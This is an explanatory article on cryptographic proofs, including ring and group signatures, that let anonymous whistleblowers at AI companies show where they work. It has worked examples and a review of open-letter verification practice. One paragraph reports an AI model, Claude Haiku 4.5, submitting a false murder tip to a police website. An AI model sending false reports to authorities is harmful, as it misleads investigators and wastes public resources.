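# Cryptographic proofs of employer or role for anonymous AI whistleblowers

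## Why an anonymous AI whistleblower would need to prove where they work

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing at an organisation to people who can act on it. At an artificial intelligence company, the report might concern a model that failed a safety test, a training run that managers hid from a regulator, or a breach of an international agreement. The whistleblower, here called the *reporter*, has to decide whether to sign the report. Signing makes the report more credible, because it shows that the reporter was in a position to know, but it also lets the employer identify the reporter and dismiss or sue them. An unsigned report protects the reporter but has little credibility, because a competitor, a prankster or a speculator betting against the company's shares could have written it.

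Cryptography, the mathematics behind codes and digital signatures, lets a whistleblower attach a proof of a statement such as "I work at this company" or "I belong to the team that tests its models" without giving their name. Whoever checks the proof is called the *verifier*, and can be a regulator, a journalist, or any member of the public.

AI employees have been asking for protected channels since at least June 2024, when current and former staff of the companies that build the most capable models published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The site AI for Less Suffering lists the four commitments they wanted from their employers: no non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism) covering concerns about risk, a verifiably anonymous internal reporting process, a culture in which staff may criticise the company to regulators and the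 public, and no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. "Verifiably anonymous" most naturally means that senders can check that the process does not expose them. The recipient also needs to check that the sender works at the company.

That second check would be important under an international agreement to limit AI development, because each government would want evidence that the others were complying. Proposals for gathering this evidence rely partly on insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on personnel, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Both kinds are useful because a device can measure how much computing a data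 centre does, but someone on the testing team would be needed to reveal that the company left an alarming result out of its safety report.

There is not yet an *inspectorate*, an international body that would check compliance with such an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to experts cited in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Until governments create an inspectorate, an AI whistleblower's verifier will be a national or regional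 authority, a newspaper, or whoever reads the report online.

Existing official channels do little to solve the problem. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for confidential and anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. Officials can ask an anonymous sender where they work, but they can judge the answer only by whatever inside details or documents came with it. Documents help, but they can also reveal who copied them. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give their staff an anonymous internal channel. A company can easily restrict such a channel to employees by putting it behind the staff login, but the login also gives the company a way to see who used it.

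Open tip forms also receive tips from software. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported the case that October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was marked as spam, and the police objected mainly to the two months that passed before anyone detected and reported it. This was only one tip, but software can now write a fluent, detailed account of events at an AI company for almost nothing, so fluency and detail are weaker evidence of a real insider than they were a few years ago.

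### How two open letters checked their signers

Open letters with anonymous signers are the closest thing to current practice. The signers disclose no secrets, but the organisers must convince the public that hundreds of unnamed people work where they say they do, which is the same problem a whistleblower faces.

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies' leaders not to let the US Department of War use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused both uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 early signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half had withheld their names, and the organisers had verified that every signer was a current employee. By 10 March the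 total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

The organisers verified people by hand. Signers proved their employment through a work email address or with documents. If a signer wanted to stay anonymous, only one organiser could see the name, and the organisers deleted it within 24 hours. They acknowledged that after deleting a name, they could not tell whether a later anonymous signature came from the same person. They also logged their mistakes, which were one false signature and two double submissions.

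Three errors in roughly 900 signatures is a good record for volunteers working quickly, but those are only the errors somebody noticed, and deleting the names destroyed the evidence that would have exposed further duplicates. For up to a day, each signer's safety depended on one person's honesty and the security of that person's computer. A court order or a break-in during that day would have exposed names. The work email check is also risky because the employer runs the mail server and can log a confirmation message from a petition's website.

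"Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. The GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the public list as of 28 July, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 were named and 267 anonymous. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave the same total that day. According to *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, signers confirmed their employment through company email or submitted proof of it, and the organisers suggested a photograph of a staff badge. Anonymous signers went through the same check, but the organisers left their names off the page.

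Those 267 people were anonymous to the public but known, at least for a time, to the organisers. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" appears on the list under that pseudonym. The blogger thezvi quotes the explanation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*: roon had signed with a real name, but the "PTF people decided it's cooler if I'm roon". Nobody came to harm, but the organisers chose what the public would see, and they could as easily have published the real name of someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

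The figure of 267 is almost a quarter of the list, which is striking given how safe this letter was to sign. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it publicly. Meta's staff had more reason for caution, since 虎嗅网 notes that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an article against this way of thinking on the same day. The share of unnamed signatories can be far higher when employees oppose their own management. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*, reported on a letter to Amazon's chief executive with over 1,000 signatures, all from unnamed employees. A report that accuses the employer of breaking a law or a treaty is riskier than any of these letters, so its author would probably be at least as keen to stay unnamed.

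In 2017, Nekrasov, Iland and colleagues presented SecurePost, a tool that let members of a group, such as activists or government watchdogs, post anonymously on social media and let readers check that the posts came from the group. It relied on keys that the group could revoke and on a proxy, an intermediary computer that hid where each post came from. Later designs try to reduce how much whistleblowers have to trust an intermediary.

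### Keys, signatures, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs

Most of these designs start from a pair of numbers. The owner keeps one, the *secret key*, and gives out the other, the *public key*. A computer can derive the public key from the secret key in a fraction of a second. No known method makes it practical for an ordinary computer to work out the secret key from the public key, though a large quantum computer would break many of the schemes now in use.

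A *digital signature* is a number that the owner of a secret key computes from that key and a message. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the matching public key can check that the signature is valid, and changing one comma in the message makes the check fail. An ordinary signature is no use to an anonymous whistleblower, because it is tied to one public key and so to one person.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits long, as in SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to reconstruct an unpredictable file from its hash. But someone can identify a guessable input by hashing each guess and looking for a match. If the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had kept a hash of each deleted name to spot duplicates, anyone with a staff directory could have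 checked every name in it against those hashes. A laptop can hash a few thousand names in well under a second.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One classic example, which Claus Schnorr published in 1989, is short enough to work through by hand. It proves the statement "I know the secret key that belongs to this public key".

Everyone knows a prime number p and a base g. The secret key is a number x, and the public key is y = gˣ mod p, meaning the remainder when one divides gˣ by p. The proof then takes three steps:

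1. The prover picks a fresh random number r and sends t = gʳ mod p.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c, the challenge.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx, and the verifier accepts if gˢ and t·yᶜ leave the same remainder.

In a small example, p = 23, g = 2 and the secret key is x = 7. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. The prover picks r = 5 and sends t = 2⁵ mod 23 = 9. If the challenge is 3, the answer is 5 + 3·7 = 26, which reduces to 4. The verifier accepts because 2⁴ and 9·13³ both equal 16 modulo 23. Real systems use secret keys of about 77 digits, so nobody can find x by trying every possibility.

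The exchange is convincing because anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same t could subtract one answer from the other and work out x. Someone who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for at most one challenge and has to hope the verifier picks it. The exchange reveals nothing about x because anyone can fabricate a perfect-looking one by choosing c and s first and then calculating a t to fit. A record of it therefore contains nothing a stranger couldn't have produced, provided the verifier chooses challenges at random. The exchange is convincing only to someone who knows that t was fixed before c.

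A hash function can replace the verifier in choosing the challenge. In this method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, the prover computes the challenge by hashing t together with the text of a message. Because the challenge depends on t, the prover still cannot choose the challenge before t. The result is a digital signature, a proof that is valid only for that message and that anyone can check later without interacting with the prover.

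Schnorr's proof still reveals which public key the prover's secret key matches. An anonymous reporter needs to prove a more complex statement, such as "I know the secret key for *one* of these 3,000 public keys" or "I hold an email that this company's server signed", while hiding the identifying part.

### Anonymity sets at an example lab

The example lab, an invented company, has 3,000 staff. Of these, 40 test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, and 6 of the 40 work in its London office.

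The *anonymity set* of a proof is the group of people who could have produced it, judging only from the proof itself. If a reporter proves "I work at the example lab", the set has 3,000 members. Proving "I test models for dangerous capabilities there" gives the report much more weight but cuts the set to 40. Adding "in London" cuts it to 6, few enough for the company to interview them all in a morning. Each added fact gives the verifier more reason to take the report seriously but leaves the employer with fewer people to suspect. No cryptographic method removes that conflict, so the reporter has to decide how much to reveal.

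Even in the simplest case, it can be hard to estimate how many people an anonymous signer could be. Someone listed as "Anonymous — Anthropic" on the "Pacing the Frontier" list could be any Anthropic employee who didn't sign by name. A tally that thezvi reproduces put 546 signatures against 5,567 Anthropic employees on LinkedIn, or 9.8%, but 虎嗅网 estimated that about one in four employees had signed, which implies a workforce less than half as large. A whistleblower who relies on the larger figure may have fewer colleagues to hide among than they think.

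The pool of suspects is usually even smaller, because the employer reads the report as well as the proof. Suppose a whistleblower at the example lab proves only that they are one of the 3,000, then describes a test result that nine people had seen. The company now has nine suspects, even though the proof itself did nothing to narrow the list. Writing style, the time the report was sent, and colleagues' memories of who complained at a meeting can narrow it further.

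### What a proof would have to achieve

The open letters' problems suggest most of the properties a better system needs, starting with proofs that outsiders cannot forge. "We Will Not Be Divided" let in one false signature that its organisers know of, and a determined forger could fake a badge photograph with an image editor or an AI model. To fake a cryptographic proof, a forger would have to break the cryptography or steal a key, an account or a device from a real employee.

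Nobody should be able to identify a whistleblower from the proof, including the verifier, the employer and the *issuer* (whoever signed something to vouch for the whistleblower's employment), even if they all pool their records. The letters met a weaker standard, because an organiser could identify an anonymous signer even though the public could not. Many people found that acceptable for a petition, but it is a lot to ask of someone reporting a crime, particularly if the employer or a government may later go to court for the list of names.

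Verifiers should be able to detect when one person sends several reports. If one employee of the example lab can send five reports that appear to come from five colleagues, an inspectorate will mistake them for corroboration. Detecting duplicates conflicts with anonymity, because recognising a repeat sender normally requires knowing something about them. The usual remedy is a nullifier, a value that is the same whenever one person acts more than once in the same matter and is meant not to reveal who they are.

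Finally, the proof must be tied to one report. If a tester at the example lab published a true report with a valid proof showing only that its maker was an employee, the company or a troublemaker could copy the proof onto a fabricated report, which would look just as authentic. Hashing the report's text into the proof, as in the Fiat-Shamir technique, prevents this. The reporter can also include the date and the intended recipient, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new or redirect it to a different office.

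A proof with all these properties would still not show whether the report is true, because employees can misread results, repeat rumours, hold grudges and lie. Nor would it show that the employee wrote the report, since a thief with a stolen account or an AI agent with its own staff account could pass the same check.

Suppose an inspectorate receives 200 anonymous reports about the example lab in a year, 10 from staff and 190 from outsiders, and that 6 of the staff reports and 2 of the others are accurate. Without proofs, the inspectors have 200 similar-looking reports, of which 4% are accurate. If all ten employees attach proofs, the inspectors can start with those ten reports, six of which are accurate. They will still need documents, interviews and site visits to find out which six. If they discard every report without a proof, they will lose the two accurate reports from outsiders, which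 may have come from a contractor or a former employee who could not get a credential.

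## Ring signatures

A ring signature is a digital signature that proves that someone whose public key is on a list signed a message, without revealing who. The signer chooses the list, known as the *ring*, and makes the signature using their own secret key and everyone else's public keys. The other key holders do not have to help, agree or know about it. A tester at the example lab could make a ring from the public keys of all 40 testers, and the signature would show that the holder of one of those keys signed the report.

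The term "ring signature" comes from *How to Leak a Secret* (2001) by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, which explains the idea with a story about a whistleblower. Bob, a cabinet member in the fictional country of Lower Kryptonia, wants to tell a journalist about the Prime Minister's escapades. If he signs the message in the ordinary way, the journalist learns his name. If he sends it unsigned through an anonymising service, the journalist has no reason to think it came from the cabinet. So Bob puts every cabinet member's public key in a ring, signs the message, and sends it through the anonymising service. The journalist can check the signature and print it so that readers can check it too. A judge can force the journalist to hand over the signed document, but Bob's name isn't in it and the journalist never knew it. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided", by contrast, held each anonymous signer's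 name for up to a day.

Bob still needs the anonymising service, because a ring signature hides which key signed the message but not which computer sent it. For the scheme to work, every cabinet member must also have a public key, and the journalist must know whose key is whose. Neither condition is likely to be met at an AI company.

### The RSA version

Rivest and colleagues built their scheme on RSA, a widely used system of public and secret keys. An RSA public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, that defines the calculation xᵉ mod n. Anyone can compute the result from x, but only the holder of the secret key can recover x from the result.

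Each ring member therefore has their own one-way calculation, written gᵢ for member i. Since the members' values of n differ, the scheme adapts all the calculations to work on strings of one common length, about 160 bits longer than the largest n. It also uses an ordinary cipher, Eₖ, which scrambles a string so that anyone who knows the key k can unscramble it, and XOR (⊕), which combines two strings bit by bit.

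To sign a report, the reporter takes six steps:

1. Hash the report to get the cipher key k.
2. Pick a random string v.
3. Pick a random string xᵢ for each colleague and compute yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ).
4. Solve the ring equation for the one missing value, the reporter's own y.
5. Run the reporter's own calculation backwards on that y, using the secret key, to get the reporter's x.
6. Publish the list of public keys, v, and all the x values in order.

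For a ring of r members, the ring equation is

Eₖ(yᵣ ⊕ Eₖ(yᵣ₋₁ ⊕ … Eₖ(y₁ ⊕ v) …)) = v

The calculation starts with v, XORs it with the first member's y and scrambles the result, then does the same with each following member's y in turn. After the last member, the result has to be v again. The inventors called this a ring because the end of the calculation joins its beginning. In step 4, the reporter works forwards from v to their own place, then backwards from v, unscrambling, to the same place. The XOR of the two strings they get there is the only y that makes the final result equal v.

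A verifier hashes the report to get k, computes every y from its x, and then, starting from v, combines the y values in order around the ring. If the result is v, the signature is valid. Changing one word of the report changes k, so the calculation no longer returns to v.

An outsider can complete the first four steps but not the fifth, because finding the last x requires one of the secret keys. This is why the signature contains the x values. Fábrega, Esteban and Barabonkov point out in *Ring Signatures* that if signers published the y values instead, anyone could forge a signature by solving the equation for the missing y.

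The scrambling is needed because simpler equations are unsafe. Rivest and colleagues first tried XORing all the y values together. A forger can defeat that by computing many random y values forwards, then using linear algebra to find a selection that XORs to the target. This works once the ring has more members than the strings have bits. With 2,048-bit RSA keys the strings are 2,208 bits long, so the attack would work on a ring of all 3,000 staff at the example lab, but not on a ring of the 40 testers. Ordinary addition is even less secure. If everyone's e is 3, nine keys are enough for a forgery, because every positive whole number is the sum of nine cubes.

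### Why more computing power doesn't identify the signer

In a finished signature, each colleague's x is a random string. The reporter's x is calculated from random values, so it is just as random. For any given report and v, exactly (2ᵇ)ʳ⁻¹ sets of x values close the ring, where b is the length of the strings in bits. The procedure is equally likely to produce each of these sets, whoever signs. A verifier therefore cannot tell from the signature that one member is more likely than another to have signed, and a guess has a 1 in r chance of being right, which is 1 in 40 for the testers or 1 in 3,000 for the whole company.

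The signer's anonymity doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out every secret key in the ring and still not know who signed, because each key could have produced the same signature. The protection against forgery is weaker, since anyone who breaks a single member's RSA key can sign as a member of the ring. A large quantum computer built in the 2040s could therefore forge new ring signatures, but it couldn't identify who signed one in 2026. This matters to whistleblowers because an employer can keep a signature for decades.

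The 1 in r figure applies to someone who has only the signature. An employer who already suspected one tester would suspect that tester just as much after studying the signature.

Variants that show when one person has signed twice, or that let signers prove authorship later, generally weaken this protection by hiding the signer only from people who can't break the underlying cryptography. A threshold ring signature proves that at least a certain number of members signed. The LessWrong post *n of m ring signatures* calls this better than an ordinary ring signature.

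### A worked example with three members

The RSA scheme does not work with Schnorr keys, the kind used in the earlier zero-knowledge example. *1-out-of-n Signatures from a Variety of Keys* (Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki, 2002) describes a method that can combine RSA and Schnorr keys in one ring, which is useful if colleagues have different kinds. The version with only Schnorr keys is short enough to calculate by hand.

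Anyone who knows the challenge in advance can fake a Schnorr proof by choosing the response first and calculating the opening number, the *commitment*, to fit. Abe and colleagues arrange the members in a circle and compute each member's challenge by hashing the previous member's commitment. The signer makes their own commitment first, then goes round the circle faking a proof for each other member, whose challenge is known by then. The last hash produces the signer's own challenge. Because the signer's commitment is already fixed, they need their secret key to compute the response.

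As before, p = 23 and g = 2, and exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Three members have the secret keys 3, 5 and 7, so their public keys are 2³ = 8, 2⁵ = 9 and 2⁷ = 13, all modulo 23. The message m is 4. For member i, eᵢ is the challenge, sᵢ the response and Rᵢ the commitment. A verifier can recompute Rᵢ as g^sᵢ · yᵢ^eᵢ mod p, where yᵢ is now the member's public key. The toy hash is (m + R) mod 11. A real scheme would apply a function like SHA-256 to the message, the commitment and the full list of keys.

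Member 2 signs as follows:

1. Pick a random k, here 4, and compute R₂ = 2⁴ mod 23 = 16. Member 3's challenge is e₃ = (4 + 16) mod 11 = 9.
2. Fake member 3's proof by picking a random response, s₃ = 2. This gives R₃ = 2² · 13⁹ mod 23 = 12, so member 1's challenge is e₁ = (4 + 12) mod 11 = 5.
3. Fake member 1's proof with s₁ = 7. This gives R₁ = 2⁷ · 8⁵ mod 23 = 1, so member 2's own challenge is e₂ = (4 + 1) mod 11 = 5.
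4. Close the ring with the secret key 5: s₂ = k − 5·e₂ = 4 − 25 = −21, which is 1 modulo 11.

The signature is e₁ = 5 and s = (7, 1, 2). The verifier starts with e₁ and goes round:

| Member | Public key | Challenge e | Response s | R | Next challenge, (4 + R) mod 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 5 |

The last challenge matches the first, so the verifier accepts. If somebody changes the message from 4 to 5, the same calculation ends at 9 instead of 5, and the verifier rejects the signature.

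The example also shows why the signer stays hidden. Member 1 would have produced the identical signature by picking k = 0 and the responses 1 and 2 for the other two members, and member 3 by picking k = 10 and the responses 7 and 1. Each signer picks three random numbers from 0 to 10, so each had the same 1 in 1,331 chance of producing this signature. Even someone who knew all three secret keys couldn't tell from the signature which member made it.

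These numbers are too small to prevent forgery. Someone with no secret key could pick e₁ and the three responses at random, and the ring would close about one time in eleven. With 256-bit numbers, no feasible number of random guesses would be likely to produce a valid signature.

Even with large numbers, a software bug could expose the signer. Suppose a faulty program reused k = 4 for member 2's next report. R₂ would be 16 in both signatures, and anyone who compared them would notice. With numbers of realistic size, such a repeat wouldn't happen by chance, so it would identify member 2 as the signer of both. Subtracting one response from the other would usually reveal the secret key as well. The proof of anonymity assumes that the program picks a fresh random k each time.

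### How large the signatures are

Both constructions need a number for every member, so the signature grows with the ring. According to Abe and colleagues, a signature in the 2001 scheme with 2,048-bit RSA keys is 2,208 × (n + 1) bits long for n members, and their own RSA version is slightly shorter. Elliptic-curve keys shorten signatures far more, because they give similar security with much shorter numbers. Nostringer, a ring signature program for such keys, produces signatures of 32 × (n + 1) bytes, according to AbdelStark's documentation, *Nostringer Ring Signatures (Rust)*.

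Other schemes produce signatures that grow with the logarithm of the ring's size, so doubling the ring adds only a fixed amount. Jens Groth and Markulf Kohlweiss published one in 2014, and AdamISZ's *Demo of logarithmic size ring signature algorithm (Groth and Kohlweiss '14)* implements it as a small working program. Groth and Kohlweiss's proof needs about seven numbers per doubling, with six doublings for a ring of 40 and twelve for a ring of 3,000.

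| Scheme | 40 testers | 3,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest and colleagues, 2,048-bit RSA | 11.3 kilobytes | 828 kilobytes |
| Abe and colleagues, 2,048-bit RSA | 10.5 kilobytes | 768 kilobytes |
| Nostringer, elliptic curve | 1.3 kilobytes | 96 kilobytes |
| Groth and Kohlweiss, elliptic curve | about 1.4 kilobytes | about 2.8 kilobytes |

These figures exclude the list of public keys, which the verifier also needs. The logarithmic scheme does not shorten the signature for the 40 testers. For the whole company, it makes the signature about 35 times smaller, but the verifier still has to obtain and process all 3,000 keys. The scheme also requires all the keys to be of the same kind. *Logarithmic-Size (Linkable) Threshold Ring Signatures in the Plain Model*, by Haque, Krenn and colleagues, achieves logarithmic size for signatures by several members at once.

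A Merkle tree can also shorten the proof. It hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. The reporter proves in zero knowledge that they hold the secret key for one of the entries, and a verifier who trusts the final hash doesn't need the list. But according to Aragon's *privacy without snarks*, such a proof involves a lot of hashing, and the usual hash functions are slow inside the most common kind of short zero-knowledge proof.

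Signature size matters much less to a whistleblower than to a cryptocurrency, whose users all store every signature. Even 828 kilobytes is smaller than many phone photographs. Speed isn't much of an obstacle either. On a 2021 laptop, Nostringer signs for a ring of 100 in 13 milliseconds. Signing time grows somewhat faster than the ring, because the program hashes the whole key list once for every member, but a ring of 3,000 should still take a few seconds.

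### Where staff keys would come from

Ring signatures already work on a large scale. Chator, Green and Tiwari (2025) note that industry has begun to adopt protocols from the ring signature family in wide, high-value deployments, and the cryptocurrency Monero uses ring signatures to hide which coins a payer is spending. But Monero's keys aren't attached to names or employers. A whistleblower needs public keys that a stranger can match to identifiable employees, and few such keys exist.

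The best existing source of public keys for a ring is probably GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. Programmers often log in to it with SSH keys, a common type of key pair, and GitHub publishes every user's public SSH keys. Mathias Hall-Andersen wrote git-ring, a program that turns these into rings. As he explains in *Git-Ring; Easy SSH Ring Signatures*, the reporter types a message and the name of an organisation on GitHub, and the program downloads the members' public keys, finds the reporter's secret key on their computer, and signs the message. In his demonstration with WireGuard, a networking software project, the signature took up 1,874 bytes. The ring had nine keys but an anonymity set of six people, because three of the keys were Hall-Andersen's own and another member had two.

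GitHub users have several types of key, so git-ring needs a method that can mix them. Hall-Andersen's *a key in the shape of a question mark* describes the one he chose, which Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers published in 1994. The signer picks a challenge for each colleague in advance and fakes a matching proof. All the challenges, including the signer's own, must XOR to a hash of the message, the key list and everyone's commitments. The signer therefore learns their own challenge only after making the commitments, and needs their private key to answer it.

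How well this would work at the example lab depends on how its staff use GitHub. Suppose 1,800 of its 3,000 staff have SSH keys on GitHub, but only 200 publicly list themselves as members of the company's GitHub organisation. An outside verifier can see only those 200, so they are the largest ring the verifier can check against GitHub, and a reporter who isn't among them can't use it. Git-ring can also include hidden members if the reporter supplies GitHub login details, but GitHub then receives a request for the company's membership list from the reporter's account, perhaps minutes before the report appears. Lawyers, policy staff and managers, who may know things that engineers don't, are less likely to have SSH keys.

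The reporter may also have trouble using their own secret key. It may be on a laptop that the company monitors, or inside a hardware security key, a small device that makes ordinary signatures and never releases the secret key. Someone with such a device can be included in other people's rings but can't make a ring signature directly. They would need a more complex zero-knowledge proof that they hold an ordinary signature from one of the listed keys.

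Nostr, an open protocol for social media posts, avoids some of these difficulties because its users generate and keep their own keys. In March 2025, *Introducing Nostringer* (Abdel, 2025) announced a program that makes ring signatures with Nostr keys. Abdel had talked to someone who wanted developers of cryptocurrency wallets to be able to review competitors' products without revealing which of them wrote the review. Another developer then had Claude build OstrichSign, a web page that lets people use Nostringer without typing commands. That developer had earlier written ZebraSign, a Mac application that created its own keys for ring signatures. Those keys had no other use, so people would have had to install ZebraSign mainly to help some future whistleblower. Nostr users already have keys, but there are only a few thousand of them, and OstrichSign's developer doesn't expect many employees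 of Anthropic or OpenAI to join. The operators of the servers that carry Nostr posts can also see who connects, so a whistleblower would still have to hide their network address.

Many AI employees probably have keys on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The app doesn't display the raw public keys, so someone would have to write special software to collect them. Outsiders also have no public directory of these keys. A journalist with dozens of the example lab's staff among their contacts might be able to check a ring made of those people, but the newspaper's readers could not.

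*Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) assigns a key pair to any social media account, even if the owner never asked for one. Several independent servers each generate one part of the secret key, and they release the parts only to someone who logs in to the account. The servers can reconstruct a secret key only if all of them cooperate. Anyone can get the matching public key immediately, so a reporter can form a ring from colleagues who have done nothing to prepare. To hide who is collecting a key, the reporter anonymously submits a list of people, and the servers send all of them an invitation.

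The team tested this with Crypto-Drop, an extension of SecureDrop, the software that many newspapers use to receive leaks. Signing and submitting a document took 66.5 seconds on average, compared with 17.5 seconds for an unsigned one, a minor delay for someone risking their job. The journalist needed 49.8 seconds instead of 27 to download and check it. A signature for a ring of 100 was 5.6 kilobytes long.

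Crypto-Book's keys are weak evidence of where someone works. A Facebook account shows, at best, who someone is, and users enter their own employer on their profiles. The social network can also impersonate its users, since it decides who has logged in. Maheswaran and colleagues suggest requiring accounts at two different companies, such as Facebook and PayPal, which makes impersonation harder but provides no evidence of where the person works. Crypto-Book also uses linkable ring signatures, so anyone who later obtains a member's secret key can tell whether that member signed.

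None of these sources would let a typical employee of an AI company sign today as an unnamed member of its whole staff. GitHub comes closest, at least for engineers. The software isn't ready either. Hall-Andersen describes git-ring as an early version that has not had a security audit, and AbdelStark, who says he is not a cryptographer, strongly discourages using Nostringer for anything but experiments. A reporter should take those warnings seriously, given what a single repeated random number could reveal.

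### Colleagues who never agreed to take part

The signer adds the other members of a ring without their consent. If one of the six London testers publishes an accusation signed by a ring of those six, the other five become suspects in a leak they may know nothing about and may strongly disagree with. They can't use an ordinary ring signature to clear themselves, because an investigator couldn't tell who signed even with all six secret keys. Publishing the ring also reveals a list of people who test dangerous capabilities, which might interest criminals and foreign intelligence services as well as the employer.

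The reporter can't easily ask 39 colleagues for permission to include them in the ring, because asking would reveal who was planning to blow the whistle. Staff could agree in advance by adding their keys to a shared directory, but then the ring would contain only those who joined, and the employer might be able to see who they were.

Defenders can also reply that the ring often adds little suspicion. If the report describes a test that only the six-person London team ran, the company will question all six with or without a signature. A ring of all 3,000 staff puts hardly any suspicion on any one person. These replies are convincing for large rings but less so for small ones, especially when the report itself doesn't point to a particular team. In that case, the reporter chooses to place five colleagues under suspicion to gain credibility, and a larger ring would usually be fairer to them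 and safer for the reporter.

Ring signatures may also make it easier for one person to do damage, since the signer needs nobody's approval. People can already publish secrets and accusations anonymously without one, so the signature adds danger mainly when the material is expensive to check. A competitor might ignore an anonymous document supposedly describing the example lab's training methods, but spend money testing it if a signature showed that it came from one of the lab's researchers. The same increase in credibility makes the signature valuable to an inspectorate.

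### Checking who is in the ring

A valid ring signature proves only that the signer holds one of the listed keys. Suppose an outsider collects the public keys of the 40 testers, adds their own as a forty-first, and signs a false report. The signature is valid, and a verifier who doesn't notice the extra key will take the outsider for a tester. Abe and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their definition of forgery, since anyone may sign with a ring that includes their own key.

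A real employee can also pad a ring with implausible signers to make the anonymity set look larger than it is. Maheswaran and colleagues illustrate Crypto-Book with a user who picks Brad Pitt, Barack Obama and Tiger Woods as the other possible signers. OstrichSign's developer posted a demonstration whose ring contained only the developer and Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013. In both cases the extra names provide almost no cover, because nobody believes those people signed. AbdelStark therefore advises choosing members who could plausibly have written the message.

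Using different rings for different reports can be dangerous too. A reporter might sign one report with a ring of the 40 testers and a second with a ring of everyone in the London office. If only six people are in both rings, and the text makes it clear that both reports have the same author, the reporter must be one of those six.

To prevent padding, the verifier can decide who belongs in the ring instead of leaving that to the reporter. Abe and colleagues include the list of keys in every hash, so nobody can add or remove keys after the reporter has signed. The verifier can then compare that list with one from a source they trust. With Git-ring, the verifier can name a GitHub organisation, and the program fetches its members' keys. But the employer usually administers that organisation, so it could remove people it doesn't trust or add a planted account whose key can sign as staff.

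An inspectorate could instead compile its own list from staff directories, professional profiles and interviews, but it would have to update the list constantly to keep it accurate. If 10% of the example lab's 3,000 staff leave each year, a month-old list will include about 25 people who have left. A valid signature from that ring shows only that a current or recent employee signed.

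## Group signatures and the power to identify the signer

A group signature proves that some member of a group signed a message, without showing readers which one. A manager admits the members and gives each a signing key. A verifier needs only one public key for the whole group and doesn't have to check who is in a ring. But the manager, or someone the manager appoints, also holds a key that can identify the signer of any message. Cryptographers call identifying the signer this way *opening* the signature.

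David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Their motivating example, retold in Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), is a company where each department has its own printer. The printer must check that a user works in the department without identifying them, but if someone prints too much, the director must be able to identify and bill them. Group signatures were therefore meant from the start to let an employer identify an employee, which is more reasonable when billing for printing than when an employee has reported the director.

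Schneier describes a simple version that relies on a trusted arbitrator. At the example lab, the arbitrator could give each of the 40 testers 50 secret keys and publish the 2,000 matching public keys in random order. A tester signs each report with a fresh key. Anyone can check the signature against the published list, but only the arbitrator has the records showing whose key it was. Because the arbitrator knows all the secret keys, it could forge a report from any tester. If a tester uses a key twice, readers can tell that both reports have the same author.

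Chen and Pedersen, in *New Group Signature Schemes* (1994), pointed out that none of the four schemes in Chaum and van Heyst's paper made it easy both to identify a signer and to add a member. In three, the authority had to contact the members one by one until it found the signer. Two could not add a member without changing the existing members' keys, which is a serious drawback for a company that is always hiring.

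### How a modern group signature works

Current schemes have five operations, which Cheng and Guo (2023), in *Concept and Construction of Group Signature with self-proof capacity*, set out in general form. For the testers at the example lab they would work like this:

1. Set-up: the manager generates the group's public key, an issuing key for admitting members and an opening key for identifying signers.
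2. Joining: the manager checks that someone is a tester, then uses the issuing key to give them a certificate, which they keep secret.
3. Signing: the tester uses the certificate to sign a report.
4. Verifying: anyone can check the signature with the group's public key.
5. Opening: whoever holds the opening key recovers the signer's identity.

The signature consists of an encrypted identity and a zero-knowledge proof. The signer encrypts their identity with the opener's public key, so only the opener can read it. The proof shows that the encrypted identity belongs to a certified member and that the signer holds that member's certificate. Without the proof, a dishonest signer could encrypt gibberish or a colleague's identity. The signer also hashes the report into the proof, as in the Fiat-Shamir technique.

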